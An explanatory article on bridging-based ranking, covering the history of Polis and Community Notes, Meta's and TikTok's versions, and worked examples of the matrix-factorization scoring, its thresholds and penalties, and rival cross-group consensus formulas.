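# Bridging-based ranking: algorithms that reward agreement across divided groups

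## What bridging-based ranking is and where it came from

Bridging-based ranking chooses or orders content by rewarding approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Its largest use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where users write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other users judge whether those notes help. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted systems of the same type. The method differs from a plain vote and from engagement-based ranking, the usual practice on social media, which puts first whatever the platform expects people to click, reply to, share or watch longest.

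Suppose a post shows a video of burning boxes and claims that officials destroyed ballots last night. Two users propose notes. Note A reads, "More lies from people who can't accept that they lost." Note B reads, "This video shows a warehouse fire in 2019," and links to a news report from that year. Eighty raters from one political camp and twenty from the other judge both notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
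|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in the larger camp (80 raters) | 76 (95%) | 56 (70%) |
| "Helpful" ratings in the smaller camp (20 raters) | 2 (10%) | 14 (70%) |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 78% | 70% |
| Replies and shares | 300 | 40 |

Engagement-based ranking puts note A on top, because supporters share it and opponents argue with it. Majority vote also puts note A first, 78 to 70. A bridging rule puts note B first, because 70% of each camp approves of it, while note A has almost no support in the smaller camp. Bridging systems are designed to favor a note like B even though it is less popular overall.

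### Ranking as a reward for authors

Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, defined the method by its purpose, as a ranking algorithm that "rewards behavior that bridges divides". His case for it is mostly about how ranking affects the people who publish. A ranking system directs attention, which people can turn into money, power and status, so whoever designs the ranking also decides what politicians, journalists and entertainers gain by publishing one thing rather than another. His example is YouTube, which in 2012 changed its main measure of success from video views to watch time, encouraging creators to make longer videos.

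On this account, engagement-based ranking rewards alarm and hostility because they hold people's attention. A chronological feed avoids that incentive but rewards whoever posts most. If posts reached more people by winning approval from both sides, some authors would presumably start writing to win it. Ovadya concedes that researchers disagree about how much current ranking systems divide people. He assumes, but does not claim to prove, that the choice of ranking makes a difference.

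Bridging-based ranking is meant to help close divides, but no platform can observe a divide closing. A platform can count positive reactions from people who rarely react alike, and Ovadya proposes roughly that as the working signal: positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. A joke about the weather might score well on this measure without bridging any divide. Bridging also doesn't mean pushing the other side's posts at people, which Ovadya points out can make polarisation worse.

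An obvious objection is that a company running such a system is biasing what people see. Ovadya answers that every ranking does this, including a chronological feed, and that the affected public should decide what the ranking rewards. This rebuts the objection about neutrality but leaves open who would organise the public's decision. So far, platforms have decided on their own what their rankings reward.

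### From Polis to Birdwatch

Software for public consultation used the idea before any large social network did. Polis, a project of the US non-governmental organisation Computational Democracy Project, asks participants to write short statements on a topic and vote on one another's. It groups people by how they voted, then highlights the statements that have support in every group. In 2015 the Taiwanese public participation platform vTaiwan used Polis to survey opinion on the arrival of the ride-hailing service UberX. reframe[Tech]'s *How algorithms can improve digital discourse* recommends the approach for open-ended questions but warns that it is less suited to topics with entrenched positions.

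Twitter's team came to bridging through a different problem, how to flag misleading posts. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview published in Asterisk magazine in November 2024, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues date the original idea to the end of 2019. Professional fact-checks often took days and covered few posts, and many users did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. Wikipedia's example suggested that a crowd could work quickly and at scale, but earning trust across the political spectrum was harder.

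The pilot, Birdwatch, opened in January 2021 with 500 participants and for a long time had between 1,000 and 10,000. Its notes appeared on a separate website because nobody knew what people would write. The team even discussed warning readers with an animation of a burning dumpster at the top of the page. The pilot had no bridging algorithm, and a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful".

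Even a supermajority rule that sounds strict gives results that depend on which raters happen to turn up. With the eighty-twenty crowd of the invented case, neither note would pass. If the mix were ninety-ten and every rater's taste stayed the same, note A, the insult, would pass with 86.5%, while note B, the correction, would fail with 70%.

Baxter and colleagues give two reasons for moving away from vote counting. They had always wanted notes that people across the spectrum would find helpful, and they had decided to publish their code and data, which makes a system that simply adds up votes easy to game. They implemented several kinds of algorithm, spent a good deal of time on variants of PageRank (Google's method for scoring web pages by the links they receive), and found that the bridging algorithm did best in their tests. The team could run those comparisons only because the pilot had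 already produced real ratings. Using public data also ruled out likes and other engagement as inputs, which left the ratings of notes themselves.

By May 2022, Birdwatch was taking raters' differing perspectives into account, according to Ovadya. The bridging version was then available for some months to about 20% of the US population, by its designers' account. Twitter launched the feature across the US in October 2022 and worldwide that December, under its new name, Community Notes.

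A drawback of the rule is that no note appears on a false post if only one camp will accept the correction. Coleman, who leads the product, replies that a correct note has little point if it informs nobody, and that readers who find it unfair may trust the whole system less. This argument overlooks readers who belong to neither camp and might have wanted the note. Baxter, the engineer who led the early work on the algorithm, adds that polarised topics can yield better notes, because both sides will accept only a careful and well-sourced one. He may be right about the notes that appear, but there would still be fewer of them.

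### How a system knows who disagrees

The table above starts with raters already sorted into camps. Real systems have three ways of finding evidence that approval crosses a divide, and each fails in a different way.

X and Meta use rating histories to identify contributors who tend to disagree. Meta (2025), in a request for advice to its Oversight Board (a body that the company funds to review its moderation decisions), illustrates this with three imaginary contributors who rate the same five notes about football videos. Alex and Harshita find all five helpful, and Maria finds none of them helpful. Agreement between Alex and Harshita alone is not enough to publish a note, because they have no record of disagreeing. When all three later find a new note helpful, Maria's rating is the informative one, because she disagreed with the other two before. Contributors don't have to declare a party,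 and the method works in any language and on video as readily as on text. However, it needs contributors with a rating history, and it detects whatever division the ratings contain, political or not. Meta raised this as a possible reason to leave some countries out, because the system might produce fewer notes where people disagree less or along socio-ethnic lines.

Another kind of evidence is a separate count of votes in each of several identified groups, such as supporters of two parties. Polis also counts votes by group, but its software infers the groups from the votes instead of asking people to label themselves. These counts are easy to check by hand. However, someone has to choose either the groups or the procedure that draws them, and a small group that the procedure overlooks has no influence as a group.

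A model can also predict from the text how different groups would react, which would help with new items that have no ratings yet. But software processes some languages poorly, and Ovadya observes that these are often the languages spoken where ranking does the most harm. Audio and video are also difficult. If the model misjudges a group, the system can record an approval that no member of the group gave, which can't happen when it counts real votes.

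### From proposal to display

Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated on 9 September 2026, describes how notes work. Any user can request a note on a post, and eligible requests appear in a feed for contributors, the users Meta has admitted to the programme. Contributors must be adults with an account that is more than six months old, in good standing, and secured by a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta admits them from a waiting list gradually and at random, partly to stop an organised group from joining all at once. A contributor can answer a request or choose a post that has none. Each note is limited to 500 characters and must link to a source.

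Notes do not show the writer's name. Birdwatch originally did, on the theory that readers would trust a named author, but participants did not want their names attached to a president's tweet, and the team rebuilt the product around anonymity. X also requires people to earn the right to write notes, and revokes it if other contributors repeatedly find their notes unhelpful.

Other contributors then rate the proposed note. Meta gives priority to notes on recent and fast-spreading posts. Raters choose "helpful" or "not helpful", and X also offers "somewhat helpful". They can tick reasons, such as that the note is easy to understand or uses neutral language. At Meta, a person's ratings count only after the tenth. Both companies compute a score from the ratings using matrix factorization, a statistical method that separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. A note is published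 if its score clears the threshold and it passes any further checks.

On Meta's apps, a note appears as a label under the post and its reshares. Meta does not reduce the post's reach. It notifies the post's author and some of the people who had reposted or commented on the post. The author cannot remove the note. In November 2025 Meta wrote that authors could not appeal, but by September 2026 they could ask for a further review, in which different contributors judge the note while it stays up. For two weeks, new ratings can take a note down or restore it, after which its status locks.

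X sends similar notifications to people who liked, reposted or replied to a post once its note has been visible for 24 hours. Musk announced in July that direct messages would follow but gave no date, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). Baxter and colleagues say that X has no button for overruling raters by promoting or demoting a single note. The company can switch off the whole system, or act on a note that breaks the platform's general rules.

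Most notes are never displayed. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes in X's public data up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had Helpful status, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% were in the category "Needs More Ratings". Yet 59.7% of the 126.9 million individual ratings were "helpful". The "Needs More Ratings" category includes both notes that few people rated and notes that raters disagreed on, so we can't tell from its size how many notes failed because of disagreement.

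Software now writes some of the drafts. X lets contributors request an AI-generated note and has opened the programme to automated note writers. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* is a first-hand account of one such writer. The bot watches for requests about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts a correction, which its maker approves before human raters see it. The maker found that an accurate and neutral draft may still not be published.

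### The systems in 2026

X's version is the oldest and most heavily studied, but its coverage of politically important posts remains thin. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports a check by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. On 19 October, NewsGuard reviewed 189 X posts that spread false claims about the coming midterm elections, and by the next day 13 of them carried a note. The 93% in the headline is the share of these posts without a note, and NewsGuard drew the sample from its own database of debunked claims. A post may lack a note because nobody proposed one or because raters did not agree on it.

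Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and move to notes, and it built its first version on X's open-source code. Growth was slow at first. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that about 900 notes were published in the first six months, and that about 6% of proposed notes were being published in September 2025. A year later the company claimed more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) calculates from these figures that there were 0.036 published notes per contributor. He acknowledges that any volunteer project has many inactive members, but worries that contributors whose notes are never published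 will stop writing them.

Meta is still testing its notes system outside the United States. People in sixteen Latin American countries have been able to sign up as contributors since September 2026, but Meta will publish notes there, and drop its fact-checking partners, only when it is confident the system works. The Oversight Board had advised in March that some countries should not get the system at all, citing delays, the small number of published notes and the risk of manipulation.

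TikTok calls its version Footnotes. When the US rollout began in July 2025, nearly 80,000 users had qualified as contributors (TikTok, 2025). Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* reported at the announcement that the company was keeping its fact-checking partners and that a footnote does not affect how widely a video circulates. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, also list Google as an adopter, based on a YouTube announcement about giving viewers more context.

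All four companies apply bridging to notes attached to posts, where it costs them little. But reframe[Tech] argues that ranking the main feed this way would reduce the time people spend on a platform, and therefore its advertising revenue. It says Meta has not followed up its early Facebook experiments, even though discussion was better in them. The companies also differ widely in how far outsiders can examine their notes systems. Selvam and colleagues know of only two, X and Meta, that have disclosed what kind of bridging algorithm they use for fact-checking. X also publishes its code and ratings, with a 48-hour delay, so anyone can rerun the calculation and see why a note did or did not appear.

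## How Community Notes computes a note's score

Community Notes starts from a very large, mostly empty table. Each row is a rater, each column is a note, and each cell holds that rater's rating of that note, if there is one: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the original algorithm, which used only 0 and 1. The pilot data covered 7,544 raters and 15,368 notes, but only about 0.14% of the cells held a rating, and the median note had four ratings.

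Matrix factorization uses these few ratings to estimate where the raters stand relative to one another and how much their positions explain their ratings.

### The equation

The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as a sum of four terms:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The global intercept, μ, is a single number for the whole data set that measures how readily raters in general rate notes "helpful". The rater intercept, i_u, measures one person's leniency. Someone who approves of nearly everything has a high i_u, so another "helpful" rating from that person provides little information about the note.

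The product f_u·f_n accounts for disagreement between raters. Each rater has a factor f_u and each note has a factor f_n, and both can be positive or negative. The product raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. If a note's factor is near zero, the product is small for every rater, so the model predicts similar ratings even from raters with very different factors.

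The remaining term, the note intercept i_n, is the note's score. It measures the approval left after accounting for how lenient the raters are and how closely their viewpoints match the note's.

Online shops and film services use the same kind of equation to recommend different things to different customers, so they use the whole prediction for each person. Wojcik and colleagues point out that Birdwatch instead estimates the personal terms in order to set them aside, and keeps one number per note that is the same for everybody.

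The intercept i_n measures the approval left over after the model accounts for one line of disagreement. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, say that the model separates ideology from note quality. This is a natural reading, but the disagreement need not be political, and "quality" is an interpretation of i_n, since a note could earn some of its intercept by being short and polite.

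The model uses one factor because, in the pilot data, adding a second reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073.

### Why the penalties are unequal

To find all these numbers, the software minimises the following quantity over the observed ratings:

Σ [ (r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²) ]

The first part is the squared error, which is large when predictions are far from the actual ratings. The rest is regularization, a penalty on large intercepts and factors. Without it, a note could get an extreme score from only five ratings. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, and much of the bridging behaviour comes from that ratio.

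Suppose ten people all rate a note "helpful" (a rating of 1), and each has a rater factor of +0.5 and a μ + i_u of 0.17. To fit these ratings exactly, the note's intercept plus 0.5 times its factor must equal 0.83, but the ratings alone don't determine how to divide that total. The intercept could be 0.83 and the factor zero, which would mean the note is good. The intercept could also be zero and the factor 1.66, which would mean the note appeals to the viewpoint these ten raters share.

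The intercept and the factor can fit these ratings equally well, so the penalty determines how much the model uses each. Starting from zero, raising the predictions by 0.1 through the intercept adds 0.15 × 0.1² = 0.0015 per rating to the penalty. Raising them through the factor adds less, 0.03 × 0.2² = 0.0012, even though the factor must increase by 0.2 because multiplying by the rater's position halves its effect. Because the penalty on each term grows with the term's square, the best fit uses both. The factor accounts for 0.43 of the 0.83 and the intercept for 0.35, with a small error left over.

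The threshold for Helpful status is 0.40, so this unanimous note fails. If both penalties were 0.03, fitting the ratings through the intercept would incur the smaller penalty. The intercept would reach 0.65, and the note would pass with support from only one camp.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the site than about publishing every good one. A bad note in public could damage the community and the company's reputation. The two values therefore reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and changing them would lead to a different set of published notes from the same ratings.

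### Two notes, ten raters each

The insult and the correction from the ballot example show what happens when both camps rate a note. A different set of ten people rates each one. Note A, the insult, gets eight raters at +0.5, who all say "helpful", and two at −0.5, who both say "not helpful". Note B, the correction, gets five raters on each side. Four of the five at +0.5 and three of the five at −0.5 find it helpful. As before, μ + i_u is 0.17 for everyone.

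With the raters' numbers fixed, the model is the equation of a straight line. If y_u is a rating minus 0.17, the model predicts that y_u will be close to i_n + f_n·f_u. Each rating is a point on a graph, with the rater factor on the horizontal axis and y_u on the vertical. The best line through these points has the note factor as its slope and the note intercept as its height where the rater factor is zero. So the score estimates how a rater who leans neither way would respond, compared with the baseline, even if no such rater exists.

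Without the penalties, note A's line rises from −0.17 on the left to 0.83 on the right, with a height of 0.33 at zero. Note B's line rises from 0.43 to 0.63, with a height of 0.53 at zero. Because the raters here sit at two points equally far from zero, the height at zero is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.17. That average is 50% for note A (100% and 0%) and 70% for note B (80% and 60%). Note A has eight supporters and two critics, but the extra supporters don't raise the line's height at zero because they only confirm the height of its right-hand end.

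The penalties then pull both lines towards zero. If the software counts them once per rating, the best values for a note with N ratings satisfy two equations:

1.15N·i_n + (Σf_u)·f_n = Σy_u

(Σf_u)·i_n + (Σf_u² + 0.03N)·f_n = Σ(f_u·y_u)

For note A, these become 11.5·i_n + 3·f_n = 6.30 and 3·i_n + 2.8·f_n = 3.49. For note B, the rater factors cancel, which leaves 11.5·i_n = 5.30 and 2.8·f_n = 0.50.

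| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings at +0.5 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings at −0.5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Overall vote | 80% | 70% |
| Height at zero without penalties | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Note intercept | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Note factor | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Reaches 0.40? | No | Yes |

Note A wins on votes but ranks lower. With equal penalties of 0.03, it would score 0.36 and still fail, whereas the unanimous note would pass. Note A's two critical ratings provide the evidence that the unanimous note lacked, so its line is steep whatever the penalties are. The unequal penalties matter most when a note has no ratings from one side.

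The 2022 formula and X's later code seem to apply the penalty differently, which affects the scores. The formula puts the penalty inside the sum over ratings, so a note with twice as many ratings has twice the penalty, and more ratings do not weaken its pull towards zero. The later code passes the average number of ratings per note to the fitting routine, which suggests that each note has a fixed penalty, so more ratings would weaken the pull. If the fixed penalty is set for a note with 18 ratings, the average in the filtered pilot data, note B scores 0.42 with its ten ratings, and a note with the same proportions among a hundred raters scores 0.52. Note A fails in both versions.

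### Learning the raters' positions

The example took the raters' positions as given, but the real system learns them from the same ratings. It starts with provisional values for every rater and note, then uses gradient descent to adjust them all in small steps that reduce the total error. Raters who repeatedly agree about contested notes move towards the same end of the line, while those who repeatedly disagree move apart, and the notes they disagree about acquire large factors. In the pilot data, most notes were highly polarised, but those with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors near zero.

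The direction of the line is arbitrary, because changing the sign of every factor would leave all the products and predictions the same. When two sets of raters have few notes in common, one set can therefore flip relative to the other from run to run, which makes allies look like opponents. To address this, X's code first fits a smaller data set, made up of one large group of contributors' ratings on notes that got at least 75% of their ratings from that group. It then uses the result as the starting point for the full fit.

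X also splits the work between two programs, prescoring and final scoring, according to Community Notes' *Open-source code*. They run separately, as often as possible, and each uses the latest data available. Prescoring estimates the raters' positions and leniency. Final scoring holds those values fixed and refits only the notes, so a new note's score comes fairly literally from fitting a line through fixed points.

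### Which ratings enter the calculation

X leaves some ratings out of the model. In 2022, a note needed at least five ratings to be included, and a rater had to have made at least ten. These two rules alone cut the number of notes in the pilot data from 15,368 to 7,088 and the number of raters from 7,544 to 3,261. The public code of 2025 still used both minimums by default when learning the raters' positions.

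A second filter removes raters with poor records. The software fits the model once and gives every note a provisional status. It then checks how often each rater's judgements matched those statuses, drops raters who matched less than 66% of the time, and fits the model again without them. Only ratings made before a note's status was published count, because otherwise people could improve their record by copying the result.

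People who write notes must pass a further test to avoid losing influence as raters. In 2022, a writer whose notes had enough ratings needed both an average note intercept of at least 0.05 and at least five times as many provisionally helpful notes as unhelpful ones. Together, the filters removed roughly half of the remaining raters and ratings.

Counting only raters who agree with the system's own results is less circular than it seems, because the check ignores notes whose provisional status is "Needs More Ratings", which includes most contested notes. A partisan who always backs one side on those notes therefore isn't penalized. The check removes raters who reject notes that both camps like or approve of notes that both camps dislike. It would also remove someone who is right when both camps are wrong, because the formula can't distinguish that person from a careless rater.

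X later added a penalty for rating abusive notes as helpful. Raters can tick "spam, harassment or abuse" as a reason for rejecting a note, and a separate matrix factorization is used to find notes that raters of differing views agree fit that label. The Community Notes code for contributors' scores then counts a helpful rating on such a note against the rater, with a default penalty of 10.

Goyal and colleagues criticise the model for giving equal influence, after allowing for ideology, to every rater who passes the filters. A rater who matched 67% of the early outcomes counts as much as one who matched 95%, while one who matched 65% doesn't count at all.

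### The thresholds and the limit on the note factor

A note intercept of at least 0.40 has been the basic requirement for Helpful status since 2022, and it was still the default in the public code of 2025. Under that code, a note also can't get Helpful status from the model if its factor is above 0.5 or below -0.5, even if its intercept is high enough.

A variation on note B shows why the intercept is not enough. Suppose all five raters on one side find the note helpful, but only two of the five on the other side do. Strong support on one side offsets weaker support on the other, so the average of the two sides is still 70% and the intercept is still 0.46. But the line is now steeper, with a note factor of 0.54, and the limit on the note factor blocks the note.

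The limit on the note factor also blocks some notes that the penalties let through. Ten unanimous raters at +0.5 failed to push a note over the threshold, but ten at +0.3 would succeed. Because their position is milder, the factor explains their ratings less efficiently, so the model attributes more of their approval to the intercept, which reaches 0.52 without a single rater from the other side. The note factor is then 0.78, well over the limit. If the ten raters were at +0.1, the intercept would be 0.69 and the factor only 0.35, and the note would meet both conditions. A group of near-neutral raters can therefore get a note through without any committed supporter of either side. Whether that counts as bridging is debatable, but their approval is better evidence of broad appeal than the same approval from one extreme.

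The rules for rejecting a note have changed more. In 2022, a note got the status "not helpful" if its intercept was −0.08 or lower. The later code sets the threshold at −0.05 minus 0.8 times the absolute value of the note's factor, so a note with a factor of 0.5 needs an intercept of −0.45 or lower to be rejected. This keeps notes that one camp likes and the other hates in "Needs More Ratings", where the public can't see them but they don't count as failures. X's code also adds imaginary raters with extreme values to see how much a note's score would change, and can reject the note if even the highest resulting score is too low.

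On 28 February 2025 X added a more direct rule, documented in *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the Community Notes ranking guide. The rule splits raters into two sides by the sign of their factor. A note counts as not helpful if each side has at least three raters, neither side's approval rate is above 40%, and the two rates average 30% or less. For example, approval rates of 40% and 20% would be just low enough. X said it wanted to improve the quality of the proposed notes that contributors see.

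### Separate models for regions and topics

X runs this calculation several times on different parts of the data and reconciles the results. The main version, which the guide calls the Core model, scores notes that get most of their ratings in places where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States. The Expansion model serves places where the feature is newer. Keeping the two separate prevents a wave of new contributors from shifting the established model. Group models fit the equation to notes rated mostly by one particular set of contributors, and the public code provides for fourteen of these models.

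Topic models handle subjects that may split raters who usually agree, where a rater's general position can be misleading. The software first assigns posts to topics by looking for seed words, then trains a classifier on those posts to find others that lack the words. Since February 2025, a post that contains a seed word stays in its topic unless the classifier gives a probability above 99% that it doesn't belong. The threshold was previously 85%.

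Each topic model uses the same equation and penalties as the Core model but has far fewer ratings. Community Notes says that filtering raters by their records would leave too few ratings for confident predictions, so X omits that filter. As a result, people whom the Core model excludes as unreliable can influence the result on these subjects. In March 2025, X also began holding back notes that otherwise qualified if their topic model did not yet have enough ratings.

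### The reasons that raters give

X uses the reasons raters tick, called tags, to check notes whose intercepts are high enough. If a note's critics give the same reason unusually often for a helpful note, the note needs an intercept of 0.50 instead of 0.40, so Note B, at 0.46, would fail.

The model handles the tag "incorrect" separately because partisans are likely to use it against notes that hurt their side. It estimates how likely each rater is to apply the tag to a given note, then identifies notes that were called incorrect by raters who were unlikely to do so. Such a note must meet a higher threshold for Helpful status, and if the signal is strong enough, the note cannot receive that status.

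Another calculation combines the tags for errors, missing or unreliable sources and irrelevant sources, and fits another matrix factorization to them. As in the main score, agreement between raters who usually disagree carries more weight, but here it counts against the note. All these checks can only hold a note back, even a popular one. X also has safeguards against coordinated raters.

### Delay, margin and lock

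A note's score changes as ratings arrive, and early scores can mislead. If a note appears under a post and is removed an hour later, some readers will have seen a correction that the system no longer supports. To make this rarer, X delays every note by at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in, according to the Community Notes guide as revised in March 2025.

A separate statistical model then predicts whether the note would later lose Helpful status. It uses the number of ratings of each type from the two ends of the line and from the middle, the reasons raters gave, whether the ratings arrived in a burst, and how people rated other notes on the same post. If the model predicts that the note would lose the status, the system can delay the note for up to another 180 minutes, or until the prediction improves. The prediction can only cause a delay, because matrix factorization still decides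 the final status.

The delay also affects many good notes. X tuned the model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that eventually settle as Helpful, which is a high limit for a service that tries to correct posts while people are still sharing them.

The software keeps rescoring a note after publication, and a displayed note can lose its status and regain it, as Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe. A small margin makes these changes less frequent. A note needs a score of 0.40 to appear, but it loses its status only if it drops 0.01 below the threshold that applies to it, which usually means below 0.39. A note that scores between 0.39 and 0.40 is therefore shown only if it was already showing.

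X, like Meta, locks a note's status after two weeks. On 12 December 2024, it extended this lock to statuses set by the Expansion model. The lock keeps later changes to the contributor base or the algorithm from affecting the status of old notes, but it also means a note can stay under a post after new facts have made it wrong.

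## Other formulas for cross-group agreement and their formal properties

The note intercept is one of several scores for cross-group agreement. Other systems sort people into groups, estimate how much of each group approves of an item, and combine the estimates into one number. All these rules rank a broadly acceptable item above one that only one group likes. But they can rank less clear cases differently, and an extra vote sometimes changes the note intercept in a way voters would not expect.

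### The Polis formula

Polis also starts from a table of votes, with participants as rows and statements as columns. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software turns this table into a score. It records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard method for compressing large tables, to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because these people would clump together in the middle of the map. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.

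For each group g and statement c, Polis estimates an approval rate:

P(g, c) = (1 + members of g who agree) / (2 + members of g who voted)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they moderate rates that rest on few votes. If three people out of three agree, the estimate is 0.8. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the rate. The statement's score is the product of the rates in all the groups:

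C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

Small and colleagues called this score group-aware consensus. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses its later name, group-informed consensus.

If the two camps in the ballot example were Polis groups, note A, the insult, would score 77/82 × 3/22, or 0.13, and note B, the correction, 57/82 × 15/22, or 0.47. Because the formula multiplies the rates, a very low rate in one group keeps the score low, however high the other rates are. Small and colleagues present this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

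The protection is weaker when a group hasn't voted. Suppose all 80 people in the larger camp approve of another note and nobody in the smaller camp has seen it. Its score is 81/82 × 1/2, or about 0.49, which puts it above note B, although note B has approving votes from both camps. Polis makes such cases less likely by showing new statements to participants more often. But the part of its selection formula that does this counts everyone's votes together, so it doesn't correct for a statement that only one group has seen.

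### Minimum approval and diverse approval

An even simpler rule scores each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Under this rule, note A gets 10% and note B gets 70%. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) uses it as its version of bridging, with groups based on political leaning, and also calls it diverse approval. More broadly, that term covers any ranking by the approval of several named groups, such as supporters of the two main US parties. Researchers have tried such rankings on social media feeds.

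The minimum rule needs a group label for every voter. Political leaning is sensitive information, and Hafid and colleagues point out that the result depends on how good the labels are. The rule also needs votes from every group, since a group with no votes has no approval rate. Polis and Community Notes don't use group labels as input, although Polis has only the votes from a single consultation.

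### How far one camp can make up for another

Every bridging rule ranks notes A and B the same way, so suppose instead that ten people from each of two camps rate notes C and D. The intercepts in the table use the same assumptions as the two-note example, with the camps at +0.5 and −0.5.

| | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in one camp | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| "Helpful" ratings in the other camp | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
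| Note intercept | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Group-informed consensus | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Minimum approval | 50% | 60% |

Community Notes would publish C and hold back D, subject to its other checks. Polis would also rank C higher, but the minimum rule would rank D higher.

The rules differ in how far strong support in one camp can make up for weak support in the other. When the camps are equally far from zero, the note intercept follows the ordinary average of the two approval rates, so ten extra percentage points in one camp cancel ten missing points in the other. Under the product rule, doubling the rate in one camp cancels halving it in the other. Under the minimum rule, strong support in one camp can't make up for weak support in the other. X's limit on the note factor moves Community Notes somewhat closer to the minimum rule, because with the camps at ±0.5 it blocks any note whose approval rates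 differ by more than 56 percentage points.

Group size matters least under the minimum rule, where three people who reject a statement can keep its score at zero even if three hundred others like it. A tiny group has less power to block a statement in Polis, which smooths each group's rate. If all three members reject a statement, their group's smoothed rate is 0.2, compared with 0.003 for a group of 300 that unanimously rejects it.

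Camp size has a less direct effect on the note intercept. Note A scored 0.31 with eight supporters and two critics and would score 0.29 with five of each, so the extra supporters raise its score very little. But this assumes that zero lies midway between the camps. The ratings alone don't determine where zero lies, because adding the same amount to every rater's factor and adjusting the note intercepts to match would leave all the predictions unchanged. The penalties determine the position of zero, and they don't have to put it at the midpoint. If one camp were at −0.25 and the other at +0.75, the height of the unpenalised line at zero would give the nearer camp three times the weight of the other.

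The product rule can rank notes differently depending on how the software divides people into groups. Without smoothing, note C scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and note D scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the clustering splits the group that gave C its 0.5 into three groups that vote alike, C falls to 0.9 × 0.5³ = 0.11 and D to 0.6⁴ = 0.13, so D now ranks higher even though no votes have changed. The minimum rule would be unaffected, because three identical groups have the same minimum as one. But its score would change if the split separated out a small group that disliked the item.

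### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

Most people would expect that a vote in favour never hurts an item and a vote against never helps it. In voting theory, a rule with this property is called monotone. The product and minimum rules are monotone as long as the groups stay the same, but in Polis a new vote can shift the map the software uses to form the groups.

Selvam and colleagues show that the note intercept is not monotone. If nine raters at −0.5 all find a note helpful, its intercept is 0.35 and its factor is −0.86, under the assumptions of the earlier examples. A tenth rater then joins at −1, further out on the same side.

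| | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nine "helpful" ratings at −0.5 | 0.35 | −0.86 |
| Plus "helpful" at −1 | 0.41 | −0.65 |
| Plus "not helpful" at −1 | 0.60 | −0.08 |

The objection raises the score four times as much as the approval does. Selvam and colleagues subtract 0.34 from each rating to allow for the general baseline and the rater's leniency together, whereas the earlier examples subtract 0.17. With their value, the three scores are 0.28, 0.33 and 0.51, so the note passes the 0.40 threshold only if the last rater rejects it.

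This happens because the model, as with the ten unanimous raters earlier, attributes much of the approval to a shared viewpoint. It therefore predicts that someone further out on the same side will like the note even more, with a rating of 1.38, which is above the maximum of 1. A "helpful" rating from that person falls a little short of the prediction, and a "not helpful" rating falls far short. The larger the shortfall, the more the model reduces the note factor and attributes the nine approvals to the intercept instead.

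When ratings are plotted against rater factors, a low rating at −1 lowers the left end of the fitted line. The line pivots around the cluster at −0.5, so its height at zero rises. Without the penalties, a line through both points would reach 1.83 at zero, which is higher than any rating a rater could give.

Selvam and colleagues also derive the conditions for this. A "not helpful" rating produces a higher score than a "helpful" one from the same person when

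s² < x̄(x − x̄) − 0.03(1 + 1/N)

Here N is the number of existing ratings, x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of those raters' factors, and x is the new rater's factor. The right-hand side can be positive only if the existing raters' factors are close together and the new rater's factor has the same sign as their average and is further from zero. In the example, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.22. Selvam and colleagues describe such cases as rare but regard the property as undesirable.

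The limit on the note factor doesn't block the note here. It would if the tenth rater approved, because the factor would be −0.65, but not if that person objected, because the factor would be close to zero. X's system stops the note with a different check, which requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero. This note has none from the positive side.

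That check removes the extreme cases, but the formula is still not monotone. If a note had ratings from 40 people at −0.5 and four at +0.5, a new rater at −1 would still give it a higher score by choosing "not helpful" than by choosing "helpful". This follows from the condition above, however the first 44 people rated the note.

### One statement for everyone, or a set that covers everyone

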